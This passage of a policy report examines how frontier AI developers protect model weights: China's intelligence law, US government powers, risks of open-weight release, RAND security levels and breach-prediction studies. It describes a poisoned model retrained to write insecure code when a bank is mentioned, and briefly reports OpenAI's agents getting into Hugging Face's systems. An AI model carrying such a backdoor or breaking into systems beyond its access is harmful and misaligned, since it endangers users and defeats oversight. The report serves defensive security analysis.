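Specialists disagree about what the National Intelligence Law requires of a company, and much of the disagreement is about the words "in accordance with the law" in Article 7. On a narrow reading, an agency can demand only the kinds of help that some other law allows, and only through that law's procedures. In 2018 lawyers from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun made this kind of argument for Huawei, telling US regulators that Chinese law did not let the government force the company to plant backdoors in its equipment.

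Tanner reads the duty more broadly. The law does not define "intelligence work", and it ties this work to a concept of national security that includes economic and technological matters. It permits punishment for "obstructing" intelligence work but does not distinguish this from declining to help. Companies can complain about an agency that exceeds its powers, though perhaps only to the agency itself, and the law provides no procedure for suspending a demand while they challenge it.

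A May 2017 draft of the law named "enterprises" among those who had to help, but the final text does not. The legislature may have dropped the word to spare companies. Tanner doubts that the change gives them much relief, because the final text still includes "organizations" and officials can also approach employees as individual citizens.

Other scholars think the law's wording matters less than either reading implies. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School has argued that foreigners give the text too much weight. Donald Clarke, who studies Chinese law at George Washington University, criticized the Zhong Lun opinion for addressing the written rules when the practical question was whether a company could refuse the government and win. The Chinese government can withhold licenses, contracts or permission to travel without citing the intelligence law. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence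 law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes the 2017 law as the first official authorization of intelligence work in the People's Republic. China had already been spying for decades, so its agencies evidently did not depend on this law for cooperation.

Clarke's question is more useful for judging security, because a developer that wins the legal argument but cannot refuse in practice still has to hand over its files. The narrow reading may matter more for routine requests from lower-level officials, because a large company's lawyers can ask them for a legal basis.

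### The same weights against two governments

Suppose Cedar, an invented Chinese startup, keeps an unreleased model on a rented cluster. It encrypts the weights, requires two employees to approve any access and limits how fast data can leave the cluster. To steal the weights, a foreign intelligence service would have to recruit an engineer, find an unknown flaw or bribe someone at the cloud company. Chinese travel limits make recruitment harder, and a warning from the Ministry of State Security could expose a break-in. Suppose this help cuts the annual risk of foreign theft from 4 percent to 2 percent.

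Cedar's three controls are meant to stop people from taking the weights without its permission, so they would not help if its own government pressured it into giving permission. Both employees who approve access would have the same legal duty to cooperate. Cedar holds the encryption key, and officials could ask for that too. Its engineers could avoid the limit on outgoing data by copying the weights to disks and delivering them.

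The government's copy would also be a new target for foreign spies. If they had a 3 percent chance per year of stealing it, independently of their chance at Cedar, the total risk would be 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9 percent, which is higher than the 4 percent Cedar faced without any help. In this example, the government's protection reduces the risk of foreign theft only if its copy has less than about a 2 percent chance per year of being stolen. An intelligence agency might keep the risk that low, but the Shanghai police, whose database was open to the internet for over a year, probably would not.

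The government may have little reason to ask for a copy of the model. It could have Cedar run the model or build a special version for it, and would then also have the help of Cedar's engineers. A copy would be most useful for secret work that officials did not want Cedar to see.

A single security score for Cedar would average these two situations and describe neither accurately. RAND's levels mostly assume a foreign attacker, so Cedar might reasonably get SL3 against criminals and foreign intelligence services while having almost no protection against its own government.

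Which of the two matters more depends on what a person is worried about. Someone worried about terrorists or criminals obtaining the model should care mostly about the first, although a badly guarded government copy would matter too. A US official who does not want the Chinese government to have the model gains little from Cedar's strong controls. A foreign customer who has uploaded confidential documents may care about both.

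### American powers and American help

The US government also has power over its AI developers and used it openly in 2026. In June, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model under an export-control directive that cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol, according to the Future of Life Institute. These orders limited the use of the models and, as far as is publicly known, did not require either company to hand over weights. They are still clearer examples of a government giving orders about a frontier model than anything in the public record on China's intelligence law.

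US agencies can also compel secret cooperation. They have used Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to obtain foreigners' messages from American internet companies, and National Security Letters to obtain customer records. A user in Brazil who shares private information with ChatGPT may see little difference between these powers and China's. Tanner contrasts China's vague law with Executive Order 12333, which sets detailed limits on US intelligence work, but the order mainly protects Americans and American companies.

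The American government also helps its developers. The FBI investigated Ding, for example, and prosecutors took him to trial. In 2023 the National Security Agency set up an AI Security Center to share with industry what it knows about threats to AI systems. American researchers at private companies generally don't need approval to travel, while some of their Chinese counterparts now do. This leaves the Americans freer but gives foreign intelligence services more chances to meet them.

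China and the United States differ most clearly in what happens when a company objects to a state demand. Tanner notes that American companies have often challenged intelligence demands in federal court. They do not always win. Yahoo fought an order for its users' data in a secret court, lost in 2008, and faced fines of $250,000 a day if it did not comply. But in 2016 Apple publicly refused to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's phone, and the FBI withdrew its demand after finding another way to unlock it.

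Anthropic had also refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The US government could punish the refusal commercially, but the dispute was public and Anthropic did not give in. No Chinese AI developer has publicly refused a demand from an intelligence agency. If one refused privately, its duty of secrecy would probably keep outsiders from finding out.

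## What developers still have to protect when they publish their weights

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models. DeepSeek, for example, offers R1's weights for download, so nobody needs to break in to get them. These developers' small security teams can still be a problem, because a developer that publishes a model holds a great deal else that others could steal, and it has to make sure that the files people download are the ones it made.

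| What the developer holds | How publishing changes the need for protection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the published model | Ends the need for secrecy | Anyone can download them |
| The same weights before release | Shortens it | They stay secret only until the release |
| Models it never releases | Leaves it unchanged | A thief can get them only from the developer |
| Training data and code | Leaves it unchanged | The weights file does not contain them |
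| Algorithmic insights | Lowers it somewhat | The weights reveal the model's architecture but much less about its training |
| User data | Lowers it somewhat | Some customers run the model themselves, but the developer's own app still collects chats |
| Computing clusters | Leaves it unchanged | An intruder can still use or disrupt them |
| Integrity of the published files | Raises it | An altered file can reach everyone who downloads it |

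### What stays private

Chinese developers of open-weight models usually keep their training data, data-preparation software and training code private, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes. A competitor can download the finished model but would need this data and software to make the next one. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) warns that policymakers tend to focus on one component at a time, currently the weights, and neglect the others.

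Even a short period before release can expose many copies of the weights. In August 2026 Z.ai let the public use its GLM-5.3-Flash model for six days under the name Ox Alpha, then revealed what it was and published the weights. News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026) reports that the model processed about 23 trillion tokens in that time. That is about 44 million tokens a second, which takes a large number of servers, all of which must hold the weights in memory.

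Computing clusters are valuable even if the developer publishes its weights. Z.ai has built a data center with at least 10,000 Chinese-made chips, according to Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*. An intruder could use those chips for their own work or, like the ByteDance intern, sabotage a training run.

Publishing weights reduces the amount of user data a developer holds, because customers can run the model themselves. According to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*, the financial company Revolut had 2,000 engineers programming with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on Revolut's own servers. Z.ai therefore had no need to receive their code. But a developer still holds the data of people who use its own app. DeepSeek publishes its models, and its exposed database still contained chats.

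### Tampering with published files

An attacker who cannot profit from stealing an open model may still want to change it. He could, for example, retrain a copy to write insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain bank, and replace the original with it. The altered model could pass ordinary tests, and the developer could not recall copies already downloaded. SecurityWeek gives the example of altered weights disrupting production at a factory.

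Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that RAND's experts rated poisoning open-source AI components as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Attackers can also target the site that distributes the weights. Z.ai and Moonshot publish theirs on Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents got into in July 2026.

A developer can publish the weights with a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash, so users can check whether their copy matches the original. But an attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature is safer because the attacker would also need the developer's private key, which the developer can keep on a separate machine.

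Neither method helps if the attacker changed the weights before the developer signed them. To prevent that, the developer has to control who can write to its training clusters and keep a record of every change. Even a company that publishes everything therefore needs some of the same controls as a closed developer. Nevo says an SL5 program should address malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft.

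### Open and closed models in late 2026

The four best-known Chinese developers of open models no longer follow the same policy.

| Developer | Weights published | Weights not published |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 (January 2025), V4 family (April 2026) | No closed flagship reported |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6-27B (April 2026) and other smaller models | Qwen3-Max (September 2025), Qwen3.6-Plus (spring 2026), Qwen4-Max (November 2026) |
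| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | A version of K3.1 Pro with stronger hacking abilities |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash (August 2026) | GLM-5.4 (November 2026), promised without a date |

DeepSeek has changed its practice of publishing weights the least. It released V4 as an open model family in April, within weeks of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma 4, according to R&D World (2026).

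Alibaba has moved furthest toward closed models. Qwen3-Max was its first major model without open weights, and the company has since reserved open release for "developer-friendly sizes" (Jordamøn, *The open-source runway*, 2026). But in July 2026 Alibaba promised to publish the weights of its flagship Qwen 3.8 Max, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026). The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, is closed again, with smaller versions to follow.

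Moonshot opened its programming interface for Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published the weights in early November. To limit misuse, it had removed cybersecurity data from the published model's training. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the published model solves 81 percent of the problems on one test, against 90.5 percent for the unrestricted version. If Moonshot still has the unrestricted weights, a hacker would have to steal them because they are not available to download.

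Z.ai changed its policy on publishing weights within about three months. It published the weights of GLM-5.3 two weeks after launch, as promised, though under a stricter license than before. In November it offered GLM-5.4 only to paying subscribers and said it would publish the weights once it had finished "security hardening". Xataka suspects the company also wants to charge for a model that is now well known, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

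This kind of hardening is meant to prevent misuse rather than theft. A developer that publishes a model chooses to let strangers run it and can first test it for dangerous abilities, though few do so thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found only one that met all four of its proposed testing standards. If a model is stolen, the developer loses that choice, and a thief who takes it before it is hardened gets a more dangerous version.

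### How a closed flagship changes the task

A developer that publishes its weights two weeks after training ends has to keep them secret during training and for those two weeks. If it keeps the model closed, it has to protect every copy for as long as the model is worth stealing, which may be years.

Z.ai would find it especially hard to protect a closed flagship model, because installing models on customers' own computers brought in 74 percent of its revenue in 2025, according to News Anyway. It would have to either keep the flagship off those computers and lose some business, or protect it there with encrypted memory and strict contracts.

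Z.ai can probably afford the SL3 controls, since it completed about $5 billion of financing in September, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026). But RAND expects even a developer that follows its checklist to need six to twelve months to put the controls in place, and Z.ai went from promising weights in two weeks to giving no date in only three months. Unless it began preparing well before that change, GLM-5.4 is probably not protected at SL3 yet. Alibaba has had enough time, with 14 months since its first closed flagship and a much larger security staff, but it has not published evidence that it put the controls in place.

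Chinese regulation could push more flagship models in the same direction. On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed export licenses for the core technology of leading models, including weights, source code and key checkpoints (versions saved partway through training). The rule would cover models that took at least 10^26 calculations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten on any of several measures. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source AI could receive automatic licenses, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

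According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and programming interfaces without a license. That gives developers another reason to sell access rather than publish the weights. In the short term, however, the draft rule may encourage developers to publish large models before it becomes final, according to ChinaTalk. A hurried release would leave less time to check the files for tampering. On November 20, the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the scope of the controls as unsettled, although exporters already have to register.

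### RAND's levels for algorithmic insights

Open developers cannot protect the insights that their weights reveal, but their other insights can be very valuable. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power that language models needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that rate it halves three times in two years, so a thief who was two years behind and stole the missing insights could in principle do the same training with an eighth of the computing power. That makes insights especially worth acquiring and protecting for Chinese developers, who have trouble buying enough chips.

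RAND's 2026 framework for protecting insights is based on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. Its five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, are defined against the same five classes of attackers as the security levels for weights.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection; private AI systems for internal tests | Small |
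| ISL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Sharing research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with access lists; screening of new staff; no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Encryption between compartments; soundproof rooms; limits on travel and remote work | Large |
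| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated buildings; staff limited to one top compartment; housing on site | Severe |

A compartment is a group of people and systems with access to one set of secrets. If a developer keeps its data methods and its training methods in separate compartments, a spy in one learns only that compartment's methods. This separation is the framework's main defense, but it also slows research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams.

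Insights are harder to contain than weights, mainly because they exist in many places at once. A training method may be in code, in a slide presentation and in the heads of thirty engineers. Limiting the rate of outgoing data also does not help much. At one megabyte per second, stealing model weights would take weeks, but sending out a 100-kilobyte description of the method would take a tenth of a second.

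RAND added six methods of attack to the 38 it had already listed for stealing weights. The new ones include looking over someone's shoulder, recruiting former employees and drawing out secrets in casual conversation. The experts considered human intelligence, or spying through people, the greatest danger. They disagreed about expensive physical measures. Most of those from intelligence agencies thought these essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity thought them excessive.

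The Chinese government already restricts foreign travel for some AI staff, a measure that RAND places at ISL4, but a Chinese startup may lack the formal compartments of ISL3. Developers that publish research deliberately give away some insights, but their papers mostly describe what worked. Participants in RAND's workshop also considered knowledge of what does not work valuable. A thief with a developer's records of failed experiments could avoid repeating them.

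### Does open release justify spending little?

A developer that plans to publish its weights can reasonably spend less on keeping them secret. Suppose a thief has a 10 percent chance per year of stealing a model's weights, and the developer publishes them three months after creating them. The chance of theft before publication is 1 − 0.9^0.25, or about 2.6 percent. For a closed model that stays valuable for two years, the chance of theft during that time is 1 − 0.9^2, or 19 percent. The open developer also loses less from a theft, because its competitors would soon have had the weights anyway.

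This argument justifies spending less on protecting weights, but it has little bearing on other security spending. The developer still has to protect user data, training code and clusters, and it needs stronger protection against tampering. It may be tempted to spend less on these too, because its users would bear much of the harm from leaked chats or an altered model.

A common objection is that companies that save on security while their models are open will find it harder to add later. Engineers who have always shared files freely may resent restricted access and approvals, and a cluster built for easy access is difficult to isolate afterwards. Z.ai's customer installations, for example, suit open models but become a weakness once the company has something to keep secret. Secure buildings and staff vetting also take a long time to prepare, so a company that waits until its best model is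 closed will leave that model unprotected for a while.

Publishing some models does not have to weaken a company's security. Google publishes the Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed, and Meta published Llama while keeping other models closed. Google, Meta and Alibaba all had large security organizations before they published any weights. The argument that publishing weakens security is more convincing for startups that published their flagship models from the beginning and never needed to guard one for long.

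This danger is still a prediction, since no Chinese developer is publicly known to have lost weights it meant to keep private. A startup that expects to keep the weights of its next flagship model private could reduce the danger cheaply by limiting who can read its unreleased weights now, while it still publishes its finished models.

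## Whether public security lapses predict how well model weights are protected

Outsiders cannot inspect the clusters that hold a developer's unreleased models, so they tend to judge its security by the failures they can see, such as xAI leaking keys or DeepSeek leaving a database open. Such a lapse could mean that the developer's model weights are also poorly protected, because it may give an attacker a route to the weights or may result from carelessness that affects them too.

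### From a small lapse to the weights

Attackers often begin with something that looks unimportant. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) gives the example of the US retailer Target, where attackers used a supplier's stolen login to enter the network and exposed the card details of about 40 million customers.

A shared login system could provide a similar route at an AI developer. Suppose an engineer uses the same account for a log server and for the cluster that holds the weights. Anyone who finds the engineer's password in an exposed log can try it on the cluster. Wiz's Gal Nagli makes a more general version of this argument about DeepSeek's database in Communications of the ACM's *AI and Cybersecurity*. He describes a risk of "potential privilege escalation", meaning an intruder might have gained further permissions inside DeepSeek's systems.

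The same article mentions the usual barrier, network segmentation, which isolates parts of a network. If the log server cannot open a connection to the cluster, an intruder has to find another way in. If the cluster also requires a physical security key and a second person's approval, the engineer's password is not enough. The risk to the weights therefore depends on how well the developer has separated its systems, which outsiders usually do not know.

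### Shared staff and management

A company that is careless with one system can also be careless with its model weights, even if no network connects the two. The same executives decide how much money to spend and how much delay to accept to secure both the chat service and the research cluster. In a company as small as DeepSeek, the same engineers may run both. Edwards and colleagues suggest that "security immaturity" causes both the faults that outsiders can see and the infections that accompany them.

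But a developer may deliberately protect its weights more strictly than other things, because the weights are worth a great deal to the company, while a leak of chats mostly hurts its users. The intruder who read OpenAI's internal forum in 2023 reportedly did not reach the systems where the company builds its models, and ByteDance said that its intern's sabotage did not affect its main language models. Both cases suggest that a security failure in one part of a company can leave another part unaffected, though the evidence comes from unnamed sources and from ByteDance itself.

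### Studies of breach prediction

There are too few known thefts of model weights for a statistical study, so the best available evidence is about ordinary organizations. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) tried to predict which organizations would report a security incident, using only external measurements. They collected 258 features of each organization's network. Five were signs of bad management, such as invalid website certificates and mail servers that anyone could use to send spam. Most of the others tracked how much spam, phishing and scanning came from the network and how this changed over time.

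The researchers had more than 1,000 incident reports from August 2013 to December 2014. They trained a program on roughly the earlier half and tested it on the rest. The program flagged 90 percent of the organizations that later reported an incident and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others. It did about as well when predicting up to a year ahead.

Even with these error rates, most of the flagged organizations would be false alarms, because few organizations report an incident. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 do. The program would correctly flag 90 of them and wrongly flag 990 others, so only about 8 percent of the flagged organizations would be victims. That is about eight times the average risk, which could be useful to an insurer with thousands of customers but is much less useful for judging one developer.

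The five signs of bad management, which are the measures most like an open database, were the worst predictors on their own. The best predictors measured how malicious activity rose and fell over time, which partly reflects how quickly an organization cleans up.

The study's evidence applies poorly to the theft of model weights. Most of its incidents were probably website break-ins, and only 16 of the roughly 700 from its largest source were espionage. Liu and colleagues left out deliberate misuse by insiders and said their method was not aimed at highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives. The method did flag Sony Pictures, their example of such an attack, but narrowly missed Target, where the attackers got in through a contractor. Two of the researchers worked at QuadMetrics, a company that sold security ratings.

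Edwards and colleagues studied nearly 37,000 organizations using 2015 data from BitSight, a company that sells security ratings and employed one of the researchers at the time. They looked at file sharing, faulty encryption settings and risky open services, including databases that anyone on the internet could contact. Organizations with more of these faults also had more computers in botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines. The researchers report correlations, not error rates, and do not claim that the faults caused the infections.

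A newer study, *Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025), used only the software visible on organizations' websites to tell victims of cyber incidents from other organizations. It covered 817 victims of various incidents, 931 victims of ransomware and 3,971 organizations with no known incident. At a false alarm rate of 10 percent, its models identified 78 percent of the first group and about 60 percent of the ransomware victims. Karir works at SignetRisk Analytics, a risk analysis company.

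Two of their other results weaken the case for judging AI developers this way. A model trained on ransomware cases ranked a random ransomware victim above a random non-victim 87 percent of the time, but a model trained on the mixed incidents did so only 79 percent of the time. If predictions get worse when a model trained on one kind of ordinary crime is applied to another, they may get much worse when it is applied to a state's theft of weights. An organization's industry alone was also enough to reach 81 percent for ransomware and 91 percent for the mixed incidents, but it can't help compare frontier developers, because they are all in the same industry.

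The models may also be distinguishing large organizations from small ones, an objection that Sarabi and colleagues discuss. They removed websites without a privacy policy to reduce the problem, but did not claim to have eliminated it. They also visited most of the websites after the incidents, so the results were not true forecasts. Accuracy fell when they used archived pages from before the incidents, a drop they attribute to gaps in the archive.

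*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) compares 18 studies of what protects real organizations, 11 of them from industry. The strongest predictor was attack surface, meaning everything an outsider can reach and try to break into. Attack surface partly reflects size. In one study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse, while dozens of security indicators together explained only another 3 percent.

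The speed of installing security updates came second. BitSight and SecurityScorecard, another security ratings company, each studied insurance claims with the broker Marsh and found that slow updating was among the best predictors. Coalition, an insurer, found that customers with even one unrepaired critical flaw were 33 percent more likely to file a claim. None of the industry studies went through ordinary peer review, and companies that sell ratings have an interest in showing that ratings work.

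*STRisk* (2024) cites earlier research in which organizations that invested more in security had a higher risk of a breach. The spending probably did not cause the breaches. Organizations with more to steal may spend more on security, and those with better monitoring may discover more breaches. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* (2021) that simple statistical relationships between security and harm can be spurious in this way.

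*Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) reports that companies increasingly use security ratings, partly because of regulation. But ratings use what outsiders can observe, and they miss much of a company's internal security, according to *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022). None of these studies tests whether visible faults predict a break-in to a separately guarded system inside the same organization, and any inference from public lapses to the security of model weights depends on that link.

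### Wiz's count of leaked secrets

Leaked keys are also too common to distinguish AI companies well. In November 2025, Wiz's *Exposure Report* examined the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, leaving out the few that had no presence on GitHub. It found that 65 percent had leaked at least one key, password or similar secret, and Wiz verified these leaks.

The list includes Anthropic but not publicly traded companies such as Google, Meta and Alibaba. Of the companies with leaks, Wiz named LangChain and ElevenLabs, which are not frontier developers, but did not name most of the others. The count therefore shows how common leaks are among AI companies, but not which frontier developers had them.

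Wiz searched much more thoroughly than an ordinary scanner does, checking old versions of code, deleted copies and the personal projects of employees and outside contributors. One company had a leak even though it had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. Another had no leak despite having 60 repositories and 28 members, which Wiz took as a sign of good practice. Wiz's researchers attributed the leaks to rapid development that security controls had not kept up with, according to SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025). As in the DeepSeek case, Wiz had a commercial interest in the result.

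One of the leaks shows that a small mistake can expose model weights. In a deleted copy of its code, an unnamed company had left a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models. Unlike xAI's leaked keys, a token like this would normally let someone download the weights, although Wiz does not report downloading any. Other leaked keys exposed the training data of many private models.

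### How much one lapse should count

A reader can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how much a single lapse should change their estimate. The numbers here are hypothetical. Suppose a developer is equally likely to have weak or strong security in general, and that 60 percent of developers with weak security and 30 percent of those with strong security have a public lapse in a given year.

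Among 100 weak and 100 strong developers, 60 weak ones and 30 strong ones would then show a lapse. A developer with a lapse would have a 60 in 90, or 67 percent, chance of being weak, up from 50 percent. For a developer without a lapse, the chance would fall to 40 in 110, or 36 percent.

This assumes that researchers and journalists examine every developer equally closely and that each developer is equally open about its failures. The next table shows what happens if either assumption is wrong.

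| Situation | Weak developers with a known lapse | Strong developers with a known lapse | Chance that a developer with a lapse is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scrutiny | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| A famous developer gets four times the scrutiny | 97% | 76% | 56% |
| 80% of strong developers' lapses become public, but only 50% of weak developers' | 30% | 24% | 56% |

In the second row, four times the scrutiny is modeled as four independent searches, each as likely to find a lapse as one ordinary year. Nearly every developer then has a known lapse, so a known lapse is less informative. In the third row, strong developers notice and report more of their own failures. If only 40 percent of weak developers' lapses became public, a known lapse would be no evidence of weakness.

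Some AI developers receive more scrutiny than others. Wiz examined DeepSeek because it had suddenly become famous. Wiz also says that ordinary scanners often miss keys for Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax services, so leaks of these keys may go unnoticed more often than leaks of better-known companies' keys.

A clean result would be more informative if every company were searched thoroughly. Suppose half the companies are weak, and such a search finds leaks at 80 percent of the weak ones and 50 percent of the strong ones, for an overall rate of 65 percent, as in Wiz's count. A leak would raise the chance that a company is weak only from 50 to 62 percent, but a clean result would lower it to 29 percent.

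All these figures are about general security, so estimating how well the weights are protected takes another step. Suppose 70 percent of developers with weak general security also guard their weights badly, compared with 30 percent of those with strong general security. Before any lapse, the chance that a developer's weights are badly guarded is 50 percent. After one lapse under equal scrutiny, it rises to about 57 percent (0.67 × 0.7 + 0.33 × 0.3). For the famous developer in the table, it rises to only about 52 percent. Even if a reader were certain that a developer's general security was weak, the chance that its weights were badly guarded would be no more than 70 percent.

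### Which lapses reveal the most

Some lapses are much better evidence than others of how well the weights are protected, though the example treats them all alike. The table ranks them from most to least revealing.

| Kind of lapse | Example | What it suggests about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A leaked login for stored model files | The Hugging Face token that Wiz found | The weights themselves may have been exposed |
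| A warning that nobody acts on | xAI's first leaked key, which still worked 59 days after an alert | The company might also miss signs of a theft |
| The same mistake again after publicity | xAI's second leaked key | Managers may not correct the causes of failures |
| An employee bypassing a required review | The change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 | One person might bypass other controls too |
| Logins stolen from employees' devices | The TanStack attack on OpenAI | An attacker had a starting point, but might not have got further |
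| A wrong setting that the company quickly corrects | DeepSeek's open database | Nobody was checking public servers carefully |
| Misuse of a contractor's access | The Mythos incident at Anthropic | Outsiders' permissions were too broad, perhaps only for using the model |

An ignored warning is better evidence about a company's management than a single mistake. One engineer can publish a key by accident, but for the key to still work two months after an alert, the company must also lack a reliable way to cancel old keys and pass on outside reports. The statistical studies support this, since how quickly organizations cleaned up problems and installed updates predicted incidents better than most individual faults did. xAI's managers apparently never saw the first alert, though, so that case is evidence of a missing procedure rather than deliberate neglect.

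Rich companies can fail in the same way, as Google did when it overlooked its records of Linwei Ding's uploads. A scan of Google's public servers would not have revealed that failure.

### How far to move

The known lapses are a reason to be somewhat more pessimistic about how well xAI protects its weights, and slightly more pessimistic about DeepSeek. They should hardly change the estimate for OpenAI or Anthropic.

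xAI's record justifies the largest change because it includes a missed warning, a repeated mistake and employees who changed Grok's instructions without approval. If these raise the chance that its general security is weak to 80 percent, the illustrative figure for its weights becomes 62 percent. Most of this evidence dates from 2025, and xAI may have improved since, although it was still slow to answer a private report in November 2026.

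DeepSeek's case justifies a change of only a few percentage points. The mistake was basic, but the company corrected it quickly and was under unusual scrutiny at the time. Its small staff is a separate reason for concern.

Most of the known failures at OpenAI and Anthropic began outside the companies, and both get more attention than most developers. Anthropic's apparent failure to notice the misuse of Mythos is the main reason to be slightly more pessimistic. But both companies have described some of their controls on the weights, and these descriptions are more direct evidence of how well the weights are protected than the lapses are, even if outsiders cannot fully verify them.

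The cleaner public records of Moonshot and MiniMax are very weak evidence that they protect their model weights better, because no one has published a search of their systems as thorough as Wiz's search of GitHub.

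## How large the gap between the best and worst protected developers is

The best protected frontier developer appears to be about one RAND security level ahead of the worst, though the gap could be as large as two and a half levels or close to zero. This comparison relies mainly on outside ratings, experts' estimates and developers' own descriptions of their controls, because public security lapses reveal little about how well a developer guards its weights.

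### What the outside ratings measure

Four published assessments compare several developers, but none of them tested anyone's defenses.

In their study of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues gave each company up to three points for weight security, one each for describing how it secures its weights, having a program to detect insider threats, and limiting who can access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two points each, which leaves one each for Google and Amazon. Only Anthropic got the point for an insider threat program. They report the average score as 17 percent in the summary but 22.9 percent in the results. Only the lower figure fits their counts, because five companies scored above zero and none got more than two points, so the total can be at most 10 of the 48 possible points, or 20.8 percent.

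In July 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman used a much stricter standard to rate AI companies on the website AI Lab Watch. One category covered how well companies were preparing to protect their weights and code from the most capable states by the time AI greatly speeds up AI research. That level of protection is roughly SL5, and no company scored above 5 percent in the category. Stein-Perlman describes his scores as largely judgment calls.

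*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria for the organization SaferAI. Firm commitments earned more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". Amazon scored highest on security measures, with nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses.

In July 2026, seven experts graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's index, which left out ByteDance and Moonshot. Overall scores ranged from 0.33 out of 4.3 for Mistral to 2.66 for Anthropic. Security was a small part of what the experts considered, and the index has no separate score for it.

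| Assessment | Evidence from | What it scored | Scores for security alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Up to December 2024 | Public statements on three points | OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft 67%; Google and Amazon 33%; Meta 0% |
| AI Lab Watch | July 2025 | Preparation against the most capable states | Google DeepMind 5%; Anthropic 3%; OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek 0% |
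| Stelling and colleagues | Frameworks from 2025 | Detail and firmness of written security measures | Amazon 74%; Microsoft 49%; Anthropic and OpenAI 40%; Meta 10%; xAI 0% |
| Future of Life Institute | Up to June 2026 | Safety practices in general | None |

The companies' ranking depends heavily on the criteria. Google DeepMind leads in one assessment and trails OpenAI and Anthropic in another. Rankings can also reverse within a single assessment. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 75 percent and OpenAI 10 percent for stating how much security each level of danger requires, but gave OpenAI 40 percent and Meta 10 percent for describing the measures themselves.

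### Why a low score may mean silence

xAI got its zero because the framework that Stelling and colleagues read said little more than that the company had "implemented appropriate information security standards". A few months later, xAI's December 2025 edition listed specific measures such as encrypted weights. The new text would presumably earn a better score, whether xAI had improved its systems or only started describing them.

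Developers have several reasons to publish little about their security. Details of a defense can help an attacker get around it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Promises also carry legal risk, since California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. When similar ratings came out in 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company's approach to safety and security "extends well beyond what’s captured".

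High scores can mislead too, because a company may not keep its written commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model, although it had promised in its framework to share test results.

A developer's silence about its security is still slight evidence that its security is weak. A developer that requires two people to approve access to its weights could announce this at little risk and would have a commercial reason to. Each of the three points in the White House study went to at least one company, so it was possible to disclose enough to earn any of them. But a developer that has published nothing could be almost anywhere on the scale, so it makes more sense to give it a wide range than a low one.

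### Direct estimates on RAND's scale

Two people have publicly estimated how secure the leading developers are. In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish gave his "informed guess" that most were between SL2 and SL3, and added that security might vary quite a bit between companies. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities. He had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and had discussed the subject with the researchers behind RAND's report.

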